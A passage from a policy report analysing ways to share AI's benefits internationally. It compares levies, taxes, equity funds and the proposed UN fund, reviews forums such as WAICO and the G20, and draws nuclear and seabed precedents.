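Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the clause would start to apply at annual profits of about $120 billion. Anthropic, by contrast, had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Even a levy on profits with no threshold would have collected nothing from it for that quarter.

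Anthropic's loss came mainly from expensive short-term contracts for computing power, and the company had made an operating profit the quarter before. A fast-growing AI company's profit therefore depends heavily on how much it decides to spend on growth. A fund that relied on such profits could receive money one quarter and none the next, which would make it a poor way to pay engineers' salaries.

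The clause would raise little even from a very profitable company. One that earned $200 billion would owe 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the threshold, or $800 million. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for an economy transformed by AI, and it suits that purpose well, but countries that need help now would have to wait for the transformation.

### A levy on revenue

Revenue is a steadier base. As an illustration, suppose that Anthropic paid 1 per cent of its revenue to an international fund, and that every quarter was like the third quarter of 2026. The fund would receive

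$17 billion × 4 × 1% = $680 million a year.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a World Bank figure that one in ten people live on less than $3 a day, which is about 820 million people. That is more than the nearly 700 million mentioned earlier, mainly because the World Bank raised its poverty line in 2025. If the fund paid out the levy as cash, each of the 820 million would get about 83 cents a year, which would do almost nothing to reduce poverty.

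The same sum would go much further as a technology budget. The UN counts 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. An equal split would give each about $7.4 million. Running a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro all year takes 40 H100s, which would cost about $700,000 at $2 an hour each. That would leave most of the money for engineers, data and electricity.

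The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). That is an average of about $2.8 billion a year, which a levy on the whole AI industry could plausibly match. The levy would raise a quarter of that from Anthropic alone. Unitaid, a global health agency, has received over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets, or about $130 million a year, a fifth of what the levy could raise from Anthropic.

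But a company has to pay a revenue levy even when it is losing money. In the third quarter, the levy would have cost Anthropic $170 million and increased its operating loss by 30 per cent. The company might pass the cost on to customers, including clinics in the countries the levy was meant to help. Companies that didn't pay the levy could undercut those that did, so a levy on American but not Chinese firms would be hard to sustain.

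The levy could also tax the same work several times. When a hospital buys software that uses a model through a cloud company, the software firm, the cloud company and the model's developer all receive revenue from the sale. A fair levy would have to tax only what each of them adds, as value-added tax does, or apply only to the developer. States would also have to decide how much of Google's revenue comes from AI when its models help to sell advertisements.

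A compulsory levy would need American consent because so many of the companies are American, and that consent looks unlikely for now. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) records that at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, opposed letting international talks on AI "drift toward global governance". An international body with power to charge American companies would be a clear example of what he opposed. A voluntary levy would not need American consent, but it would depend on the companies' willingness to pay.

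### Taxing AI where people use it

If a government can tax what foreign AI companies earn from its residents, it can collect money from them without an international fund. It would set the rate and spend the proceeds through its ordinary budget, so this option preserves the most domestic control.

The T20 think tanks published *Algorithmic Value and Global Fiscal Coordination* (Kulkarni and Ajay, 2025) during South Africa's G20 presidency. The paper starts from the concern that AI transfers value from poorer countries that use it to the countries that create it. It proposes principles for determining where and when AI creates value, how much of that value to tax, and how to manage and redistribute the money.

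Deciding where AI profits should be taxed is difficult even in a simple case. Suppose a bank in Nairobi pays an American company for a model that runs in an Irish data centre. Kenya could argue that the value arises where the bank uses the model's answers, Ireland that it arises where the machines produce them, and the United States that it arises where the researchers built the model. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office, and an AI company can serve millions of users without one. Kulkarni and Ajay therefore call for revised treaties and an international framework in which states could negotiate and settle disputes.

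The brief, published on 6 November 2025, called for the G20 to begin this work under South Africa's presidency. Less than four weeks later, the presidency passed to the United States, which had the most to lose from the change.

Some governments have tried to tax digital companies' local revenue without waiting for new treaties. Canada planned a 3 per cent tax of this kind on large technology companies, but dropped it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country that depends on American models as well as American trade would find it even harder to keep such a tax under pressure. It has the legal power to tax, but doing so could raise *p*, the chance that it loses access to something it needs.

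The tax would also raise the least in the countries that most need the money. If people and firms in a poor country spent $50 million a year on foreign AI services, a 3 per cent tax would raise $1.5 million. Germany or Japan would collect far more because their residents spend more, and people who use free models generate little or no revenue to tax. Unless rich countries passed on some of what they collected, the tax would help India and Brazil much more than Malawi. It is still worth having for a state that can collect it, because the revenue would not depend on a donor or fund continuing to pay.

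### Shares in AI companies

An international fund could buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and pay out the dividends. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a multilateral version of an "AI Growth Bond". The fund's main attraction is that it works like insurance. If AI makes its owners very rich while destroying jobs elsewhere, the fund's shares rise in value just as more people need help.

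The drawback is that someone must first pay for the shares. Suppose donors gave the fund $3 billion and it bought shares that paid 1 per cent a year in dividends. It could distribute only $30 million a year. Companies that put all their money into growth may pay no dividends. Selling 4 per cent of the shares each year would bring in $120 million at first, but the sum would fall in a market crash. Companies could donate shares instead, which would cost them no cash but would dilute their existing owners.

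Shares also bring votes. A fund that owned 1 per cent of a company could ask questions at its annual meeting and perhaps press it to serve more countries, but could not stop it from withdrawing a model. Recipient states would have to agree on how to use this small influence. Shares suit a country worried about the effects of AI in ten or twenty years better than one that wants to train engineers this year.

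### The UN's proposed fund

The United Nations has concentrated on voluntary contributions to a development fund. In September 2024, its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", and in July 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on financing options with a more detailed plan. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and run for a limited time. It would help the poorest countries acquire basic skills, computing power, data, models and a national AI strategy over two to four years. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

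A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other groups, including representatives of recipients, would make the decisions. Independent experts would assess proposals, and some grants would depend on results. Under a similar system at the Global Fund, national bodies design and run the programmes, but funding depends on meeting agreed targets. A health ministry could thus choose which AI project to propose, but could not spend the money on nurses instead of chips.

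The report suggests several ways to raise the money:

- **Small contributions from transactions.** Large technology platforms would volunteer 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions, so this would require payment networks and online shops as well as AI companies. At those rates, Anthropic's annualised revenue would yield only $7 million to $34 million.
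- **Bonds.** Donor governments would make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the fund would borrow against them to spend the money at once. A similar scheme nearly doubled the vaccine alliance Gavi's funding in its first five years. The pledges would commit future parliaments, which donors may dislike. Chips would also wear out long before donors finished paying for them, so bonds make more sense for power lines and training colleges.
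- **Debt relief.** A creditor would cancel a debt if the borrower spent an equivalent amount on AI. This would take more control over the recipient's budget than a grant, and a country that could not have repaid the debt anyway might end up with a new bill.

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The 1 per cent levy on Anthropic would raise $2.7 billion over four years, so the target is modest by the industry's standards. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related UN network on AI training and cooperation, so governments have evidently been more willing to offer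 their own institutions than cash.

The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when Guterres spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). No pledges are publicly known. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South, and participants proposed funding shared regional pools of GPUs (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find donors.

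The UN's record with a smaller fund is not encouraging. Donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026 to the Digital Cooperation Fund, which began in 2023 and covers AI governance among other things. The new fund would need about 350 times as much. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) lists twelve donors, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation. The United States and China are not on the list.

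African institutions and leaders have proposed larger funds of their own. A summit there in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but the UN report on financing warns that several recent announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, and UNDP (2026) reported in October that officials had met to move it "from launch to delivery". In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund (Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Even if one of these succeeded and covered the whole continent, the 48 vulnerable countries that the UN report counts in other regions might still get nothing. Competing funds could also duplicate each other's staff and seek money from the same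 donors.

### What money can and can't buy

Cash lets recipient governments choose how to spend it, which is part of domestic control. A government that receives $7 million in credits for an American model can use them only for that model. With $7 million in cash, it could buy the same credits, rent chips for an open-weight model, or repair the electricity supply needed to use either one. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may therefore value cash more highly than goods or services of equal cost.

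This argument is weaker for the schemes that donors discuss. The UN fund would pay only for AI projects, and a fund that sent money directly to households would let people decide how to spend it but give their government no say. Payments to governments avoid that problem, but some governments would waste or steal the money, and donors that tried to prevent this would soon be approving budgets again. Of the four methods, only taxation where users live leaves the spending entirely to the recipient state.

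Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that providing technology often does more good than transferring money, partly because aid brings conditions and distortions. Their main example is the telephone, which has helped people in low-income countries earn more, learn more and get help in emergencies. But many of those people chose and paid for their own phones, as cash would allow them to do. The example therefore supports spending on technology, but it doesn't show that donors should choose the technology.

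The more serious objection is that money does not end a state's dependence on foreign technology. A state could spend its whole share on subscriptions to a foreign model and lose access in an afternoon, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Money could not have bought access to Mythos 5 that week, and it does not replace an American chip licence. According to the November brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a country needs expertise and relevant data as well as computing power and models. Expertise and data take years to build, even with a generous budget.

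Money can still reduce the damage from a cut-off if the state spends it on a backup, trained staff and data that it owns. It can also help a small state demand better terms. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that a buyer's right to shut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". A supplier is more likely to accept such a condition from a group of states with money to spend than from a group asking for free access. States remain dependent partly because a finance minister will often fund a clinic that is needed today over a backup that may never be needed. A fund could set aside part of each grant for backups, but states would then lose some of the freedom that makes cash attractive.

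## The forums where terms are set

Mottley's condition of sale would carry more weight if many buyers demanded it together, but they need a forum where they can agree on it and a supplier's government that will listen. In 2024 most states took no part in the main talks on AI outside the UN. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* counted seven countries in all seven leading initiatives and 118 in none. The other 68 of the UN's 193 members took part in some but not all.

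The count excludes UN initiatives, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so it measures exclusion from smaller groups rather than from all discussion of AI. It is also out of date, although *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a New York University brief, still used the figure of 118 in January. Since the count, many Global Majority governments have endorsed declarations from summits in Paris and New Delhi, and China has founded an organisation with 38 signatories, including Laos, Lesotho and Togo. Adding that organisation to the original seven initiatives would reduce the number of countries that belong to all of them to zero, because no G7 member has joined it, and would probably take a couple of dozen off the 118. But a government can sign several declarations and still have no say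 in whether it gets a model.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Powers | Funding | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members; companies and civil society also take part | It does not negotiate | Discussion | Voluntary contributions | A yearly meeting since July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 38 signatories | One vote each; consensus, then a majority | Common standards and joint projects | Little known | A founding agreement and Chinese offers of training |
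| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Political commitments | Mainly the presidency | Nine voluntary objectives |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Each decides whether to sign | Political commitments | Mainly the host | Declarations and voluntary charters |

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The Advisory Body recommended a policy dialogue, open to every state and held twice a year, and a scientific panel to inform it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, but the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets only once a year, for two days. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups use it to compare practices and discuss the panel's reports. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format", and the Assembly gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget.

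The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. This mandate did not allow the session to produce binding commitments on models, chips or money. A government that had just lost and regained access to Fable 5 could complain in Geneva about the loss, but the United States had no duty to offer anything in return.

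Camelli and de Mooij had warned beforehand against two days of scripted national statements. They wanted governments to use the first session and the second, due in May 2027, to prepare a roadmap with six annexes, under which each state would keep its own AI law. One annex would link regional computing centres, shared access to chips, data in many languages and a voluntary fund. Another would create a common framework for testing frontier models, and a third would supply templates for recognising other states' rules.

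This is close to the framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed, and it would put safety and benefits in the same document. But governments are meant to negotiate the annexes, which they can't do in the Dialogue. The Assembly would have to change the mandate or hand the text to a separate conference, and the United States could stay away from either. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

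The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who do not represent their governments. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A majority could therefore appoint experts despite American objections, but it could not require an American company to give the panel access to its models.

The panel could still be useful to a state without a testing institute. If a frontier state recommends a safety rule but says the reasons are secret, other states can ask the panel whether the rule is plausible. The Advisory Body compared its proposed panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It wanted the panel to produce an annual report, quarterly digests and urgent reports on new risks. The comparison is limited because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while much of the evidence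 about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them.

### What civil society groups asked of the Dialogue

Two coalitions asked for a good deal more than a discussion. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) makes five demands:

- End "AI extractivism", in which communities in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and undervalued data work but have little say in AI and little share of its benefits.
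- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to international cooperation on AI. In climate law, this principle means that every state has obligations but those most responsible for the problem, and most able to pay, must do more.
- Hold companies accountable for what happens in their data and AI supply chains.
- Design rules on data that lead to fairness between countries.
- Invest in public computing power on a global scale.

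The coalitions criticise Chinese as well as American corporations, which they say control over 90 per cent of AI data-centre capacity. Camelli and de Mooij give a similar figure from the International Telecommunication Union, but it covers only data centres that other organisations use for AI work and excludes those that companies keep for themselves.

The demand for differentiated responsibilities would change benefit-sharing the most, because it would make contributions to the UN fund mandatory for frontier states instead of voluntary. It would also start an argument about China. Climate negotiators have disagreed for decades over whether China should pay as a rich country or receive money as a developing one. China is one of the two frontier states in AI, but it presents itself as part of the Global South. A rule based on who hosts frontier developers would require China to pay, while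 a rule based on income per person might not.

The coalitions make a moral case about extraction, but countries with minerals or data-centre sites also have bargaining power, because they can withhold these resources without the UN's permission. Countries with neither would gain more from public computing power, which needs a large, continuing budget that the Dialogue cannot provide.

Camelli and de Mooij want technology companies to take an active part in negotiations, since they control most of the models and chips. They also warn that smaller states could end up negotiating with firms whose technical knowledge gives them political influence. Excluding the companies would not remove that influence, because governments would still need them to deliver whatever was agreed. It would be safer to publish what companies ask for and let only governments decide.

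### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system, but Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

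WAICO's membership reached 38 within about a month of the ceremony. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists 37 of the members. It places 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not Egypt, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reported that India did not join.

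On paper, the voting rules favour small members. According to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Сытник, 2026), a commentary by a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of states, the agreement gives each member one vote in the organisation's council. The council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a majority, apparently of two-thirds. The organisation's work covers only civilian uses of AI, so members keep full control of their military systems.

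If all 38 signatories ratify and vote, a two-thirds majority requires 26 votes. China could be outvoted, and the 13 African members could block a decision by voting together against it. They would have no such power in the G7 or in a project where the United States held 52 per cent of the votes. But equal votes apply only to what the council decides. Even if it resolved that every member should have access to the best Chinese models, Moonshot's chips would still be in China, under Chinese law. Сытник asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or extend Chinese influence.

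The agreement seems to commit members to very little. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists its objectives as international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe and ethical systems. The organisation is to pursue these by harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source software. Neither the RCC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions a right to any particular model, amount of compute or sum of money.

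China has made its own offers. President Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or 27 for each of the other 37 signatories if nobody else received any. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), lists cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings among China's other offers. Weather warnings are the kind of narrow application that Dennis and colleagues recommended starting with. They could save lives without giving anyone a dangerous model, and each government would still decide when to evacuate a town.

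CEIAS is sceptical about the organisation itself, which it describes as mostly a container for work China already does with individual countries. The Shanghai conference where the states signed also issued two action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). A Chinese aid programme could have produced plans and training places without a new treaty. A better sign of change would be a decision that the other members made and China had to carry out.

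That will take time, because the organisation was still not fully operating in November. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry welcomed the country's ratification, the first by any member, and promised to help get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement a few days later (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

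WAICO's work on standards could matter more than its training courses. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap and capable open-weight models support China's attempt to set rules with the Global South. Developers who build on Chinese models will want software and tests that work with them, and an organisation that harmonises standards could make those the default. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real variety or the spread of Chinese-led standards. Much will depend on whether other members have engineers to send to the working groups, and SESEC notes that most have limited technical capacity.

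### The G20 under an American presidency

The G20 brings together the United States, China, India, Brazil and other large economies. It works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so each year's presidency has great influence over the agenda.

The United States used that influence to steer the discussion towards jobs. Ministers agreed the AI Prosperity Objectives of the G20 (2026) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. Eight of the nine aims concern education, training and careers, and the other encourages members to share information about technical workforces and good ways of adopting AI. Ministers promised only to "seek to" pursue the aims, taking national circumstances into account, and specified no sums or deadlines. Companies and universities can support them through a voluntary compact.

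The introduction affirms the value of investing in computing power, and the fourth objective would give students access to powerful computers through research placements and doctorates that industry pays for. A student in Jakarta could benefit from this, particularly if the work led to a job at home. But Indonesia's health ministry would not receive any chips, and the company that paid for the doctorate could choose its subject.

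The objectives leave domestic control untouched because they require only what a government might do anyway. Skills are a sensible subject, but the Chapel Hill text does not mention how to tax AI across borders. The G20 think tanks had been calling for work on that a year earlier, under South Africa's presidency.

The host also influences who comes. President Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit, so a founding member lost its place for a year over a dispute with one government. The African Union has had its own seat since 2023. Leaders are due to meet near Miami in mid-December 2026, and Britain takes the presidency in 2027. Britain could put compute on the agenda, but the United States and China would each have to agree to any text.

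### The summits after New Delhi

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host invites governments and companies, drafts a declaration and asks governments to endorse it. Governments can decline, as the United States and Britain did with the Paris declaration in 2025. Nearly 90 governments and international organisations, including both frontier states, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose promises are voluntary.

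Besides issuing declarations, the summit series prompted governments to set up AI safety institutes, whose network now runs joint tests. France used its summit to launch Current AI with about $400 million in initial commitments. In both cases, the summit gave ministers a deadline and an audience, and a smaller group with its own staff or money did the work afterwards.

Each summit's host can add or drop subjects. India gave much more attention to access than Britain had, but Switzerland, which plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could drop the subject. To get results from the Indian charter, Switzerland could ask each government to report how many computing hours, datasets or testing tools it has shared. Embarrassment would be the only penalty for sharing nothing, but that is a stronger incentive than the charter now provides.

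### Universal membership and small groups

The usual case for the UN is that people will regard rules as fair only if those who live under them helped write them. The Advisory Body adds a practical argument that AI governance must be global to prevent races and a decline in standards, because incidents cross borders and companies can move.

At present this practical argument is stronger for benefits than for safety. Most of the 118 countries in the UN count have no frontier developer or large computing cluster. Excluding them from a safety agreement would therefore create few immediate dangers, but excluding them from an agreement on access would defeat much of its purpose. For example, a continuity clause that the G7 negotiated for its own hospitals would not protect a hospital in Lusaka.

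Small groups are often quicker than the UN. Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. The UN took 22 months to get from the Advisory Body's report to a two-day discussion, and the ten-member testing network carried out much of its joint work in about the same time. A few governments that trust each other can also share secret evidence about a model that they would never show to all 193 UN members.

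An agreement on access to models seems to depend less on the number of governments involved than on whether the supplier takes part and wants something from the others. The G7 has only seven members and has not agreed on access. The G20 includes both frontier states, but it agreed mostly on training. WAICO, with 29 countries, still went from proposal to signature in less than a year, partly because it required so little of them.

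States may be able to combine the two approaches. The United States and a few partners could draft a continuity clause, take it to the Global Dialogue for criticism before signing it, and let any state join on the same terms. The founders might still write conditions that suit themselves, such as security requirements that only rich countries can afford. Giving the African Union and other regional bodies a seat during the drafting would reduce this risk without slowing the work much. It would also let a small country object without sending its own experts to every meeting.

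### Two camps, or two offers

Competition between the United States and China could help other states by giving each of them a second offer, but only while they can accept it. As the earlier calculation showed, a state with a better alternative will tolerate less risk of being cut off, so its supplier has to make more believable promises.

In August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The United States has reason to worry that chips or advanced models it supplies to partners that work with both sides could reach Chinese developers. But a general ban on joining WAICO would go much further than guarding against that, because a country can attend a Chinese training course without passing on any chips.

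Kenya has the most obvious problem because it belongs to both WAICO and the testing network, where it is the only Global Majority member and works with the United States and its allies. If Kenya had to choose and left the network, it could lose its part in designing tests, and the network would have no African member. If it left WAICO instead, it could lose its vote there, and WAICO would lose one of its few members with experience of international AI testing.

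Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of WAICO, and the American rule of November 2026 introduced chip licences for all three. The rule also covers Singapore and Thailand, which are not on the membership list, so the overlap does not show that Washington was punishing the three for joining. Still, a government that needs American licences for its data centres will think carefully before taking a prominent part in a Chinese-led organisation.

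It is less clear what a state would give up by staying out of WAICO. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whether or not their government has signed the agreement. For membership to improve a state's outside option, China would have to reserve something valuable for members, such as chips, a guaranteed hosted service or real influence over standards. If it does, states will have to give up more when they choose between the two camps. For now, a government under American pressure could leave the organisation and keep using models such as Kimi.

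### Which forum could decide what

A forum can set terms for something only if the states that control it take part and accept the result. The suitable forum therefore differs for models, test standards, compute and money, and it has to be identified separately for American and Chinese models.

| Subject | Who has to agree | Most suitable forum | Agreed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | The US government and the developer | The G7 with invited partners, or direct talks | No guarantee |
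| Chinese models behind an API | The Chinese government and the developer | WAICO, or direct talks | A general aim of wider access |
| Test standards | The regulators that will rely on the tests | The testing network for methods; regulators for recognition | Shared principles and first guidance |
| Compute | The United States for most chips; the host and members for a shared centre | The G20 for supply; regional bodies for dividing the hours | General support for investment |
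| Money | Whoever pays | The General Assembly to create a fund; donors to fill it | A proposed UN fund without known pledges |

The G7 has an advantage in negotiating access to models because the United States and some of its closest allies are already members. The standards forum that Altman proposed at Evian would still need the United States to agree to limit its export controls. China could guarantee access through WAICO to models that run on Chinese machines, though states that have downloaded the weights would not need this guarantee.

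Test standards need the least political agreement. Two regulators can accept each other's results without waiting for anyone else, and the network can supply the methods. But the network and WAICO could produce different tests, and a company in Kenya would then have to satisfy both. The Advisory Body proposed a UN standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and tests and identify gaps. It noted that standards bodies have not agreed on definitions even of fairness, safety and transparency. A register could not force anyone to change a test, but it would show where one test could replace two.

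Compute is harder to share because a regional body can divide computing time but can't issue an American export licence. The G20 is the natural place to seek a general commitment on such licences, but the Chapel Hill objectives don't contain one. The Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise access to computing power that even the richest countries struggle to get. It aimed instead for a minimum level for countries that have no other way to obtain it. A few licences for shared public computing centres could help provide that minimum.

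The only legal power the UN has that the other forums lack is over money. Under its Charter, the General Assembly can charge members for the organisation's expenses and approve the budget by a two-thirds majority. It could use this power to pay for a small permanent staff, travel for delegates from poor countries, or a shared library of tests. A fund of several billion dollars would be harder to finance this way. The United States is assessed for the largest share of the regular budget and has often paid late, so if a majority approved a large AI fund against American opposition, the money might never be paid.

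## What earlier sharing regimes delivered

Governments argued over who should pay for shared technology, and who should control it, long before AI. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) concludes that past attempts at international benefit-sharing had mixed results and rarely reduced imbalances of power. Its examples come from global health and outer space, and there are others in nuclear energy, deep-sea mining and particle physics. Some of the organisations in these fields delivered most of what they promised, while others have had almost nothing to share.

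### Nuclear help in return for inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known case of conditional access, and Chips for Peace follows much the same logic. A state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. In return, it can expect help with peaceful uses. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). But it doesn't specify a supplier, amount or deadline, so a state that receives little would struggle to prove a breach.

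A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons still chooses its own energy policy and regulates its own reactors, but it gives up the option of building a bomb and some secrecy about its facilities. Most states have kept these commitments. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and three of those (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty.

The suppliers have been less consistent. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections, although India had tested nuclear weapons. Countries that had accepted inspections for decades could reasonably ask what their restraint had gained them. A frontier state would cause similar resentment if it gave its best models to a favoured partner that ignored the safety rules everyone else had to follow.

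The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the easiest part of the nuclear bargain to measure. Recipient governments propose projects based on their own priorities. The EU noted in EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026) that health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security received the most money in 2025. Members agree on a yearly target for the programme's main fund and a suggested share for each country, but payment is voluntary.

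IAEA members pay fairly reliably for technical cooperation. According to the agency's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), they paid €91.2 million that year, or 95 per cent of the target, and the percentage had not fallen below 92 in ten years. Of 177 members, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Many of the 50 owed very little, such as Malawi, whose share was €1,920. Spain owed nearly €2 million and also paid nothing, but this barely affected the total because the United States and China, which together owed about 40 per cent, each paid almost everything.

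Meeting the programme's funding target means less because the target was low. Including extra donations, the programme received about €1.1 billion over the decade, well under half of what the UN wants for its AI fund. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, acknowledged that payments reached 99.6 per cent of the target in 2025. It still complained that new resources for the programme had declined and that funding was not "sufficient, assured and predictable".

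The bloc also insisted that nuclear security should not become a condition for receiving help. A frontier state would probably face the same objection whenever it tried to add a safety rule to an AI agreement after others had joined.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear help has encouraged the spread of weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined IAEA projects since 1972 and found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Causation could partly run the other way, since governments that already wanted a bomb had reason to ask for such help. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian programmes rarely lead to weapons, largely because governments that feared this outcome intervened to prevent it.

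Both findings can be true, because some kinds of help may make a bomb easier to build while inspections and political pressure discourage states from building one. The IAEA can support cancer treatment without teaching anyone to enrich uranium. A supplier of general-purpose AI has more trouble separating beneficial uses from harmful ones, because the same model may help both doctors and hackers.

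### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA also runs a bank of reactor fuel for countries that lose their supply, which is the closest precedent for a continuity clause backed by a physical replacement. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan. A member can apply if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or by any other means. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036.

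The IAEA owns the uranium in the bank, and a state can use the bank without giving up its right to enrich its own. But according to the IAEA, the law of Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank, governs the site's safety and security, though the site must also meet the agency's standards. The IAEA also had to negotiate transit agreements with China and Russia, so a country that lost its fuel in a dispute with Russia might need Russia's cooperation to receive the replacement.

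No country had requested uranium from the bank when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank is a form of insurance, so it can be worthwhile even if it is never used. It may also discourage suppliers from threatening a cut-off, although the lack of requests may only show that the commercial market has kept working. But its stock could fill only one large reactor, and there are about 440 reactors in the world, so a dispute that affected several countries would exhaust it quickly.

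An AI version of the fuel bank could store tested open-weight models and keep enough chips ready to run them for hospitals that lost their usual supplier. It could serve more countries than the original because every applicant could have a copy of the same model, and only the chips would run short. But it would have to keep replacing its models and eventually its chips, while uranium in a sealed cylinder remains useful for decades.

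### Compulsory technology transfer under the sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was much more specific than the NPT about what companies had to share. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, "the common heritage of mankind". Part XI set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining and distribute some of the income, and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise.

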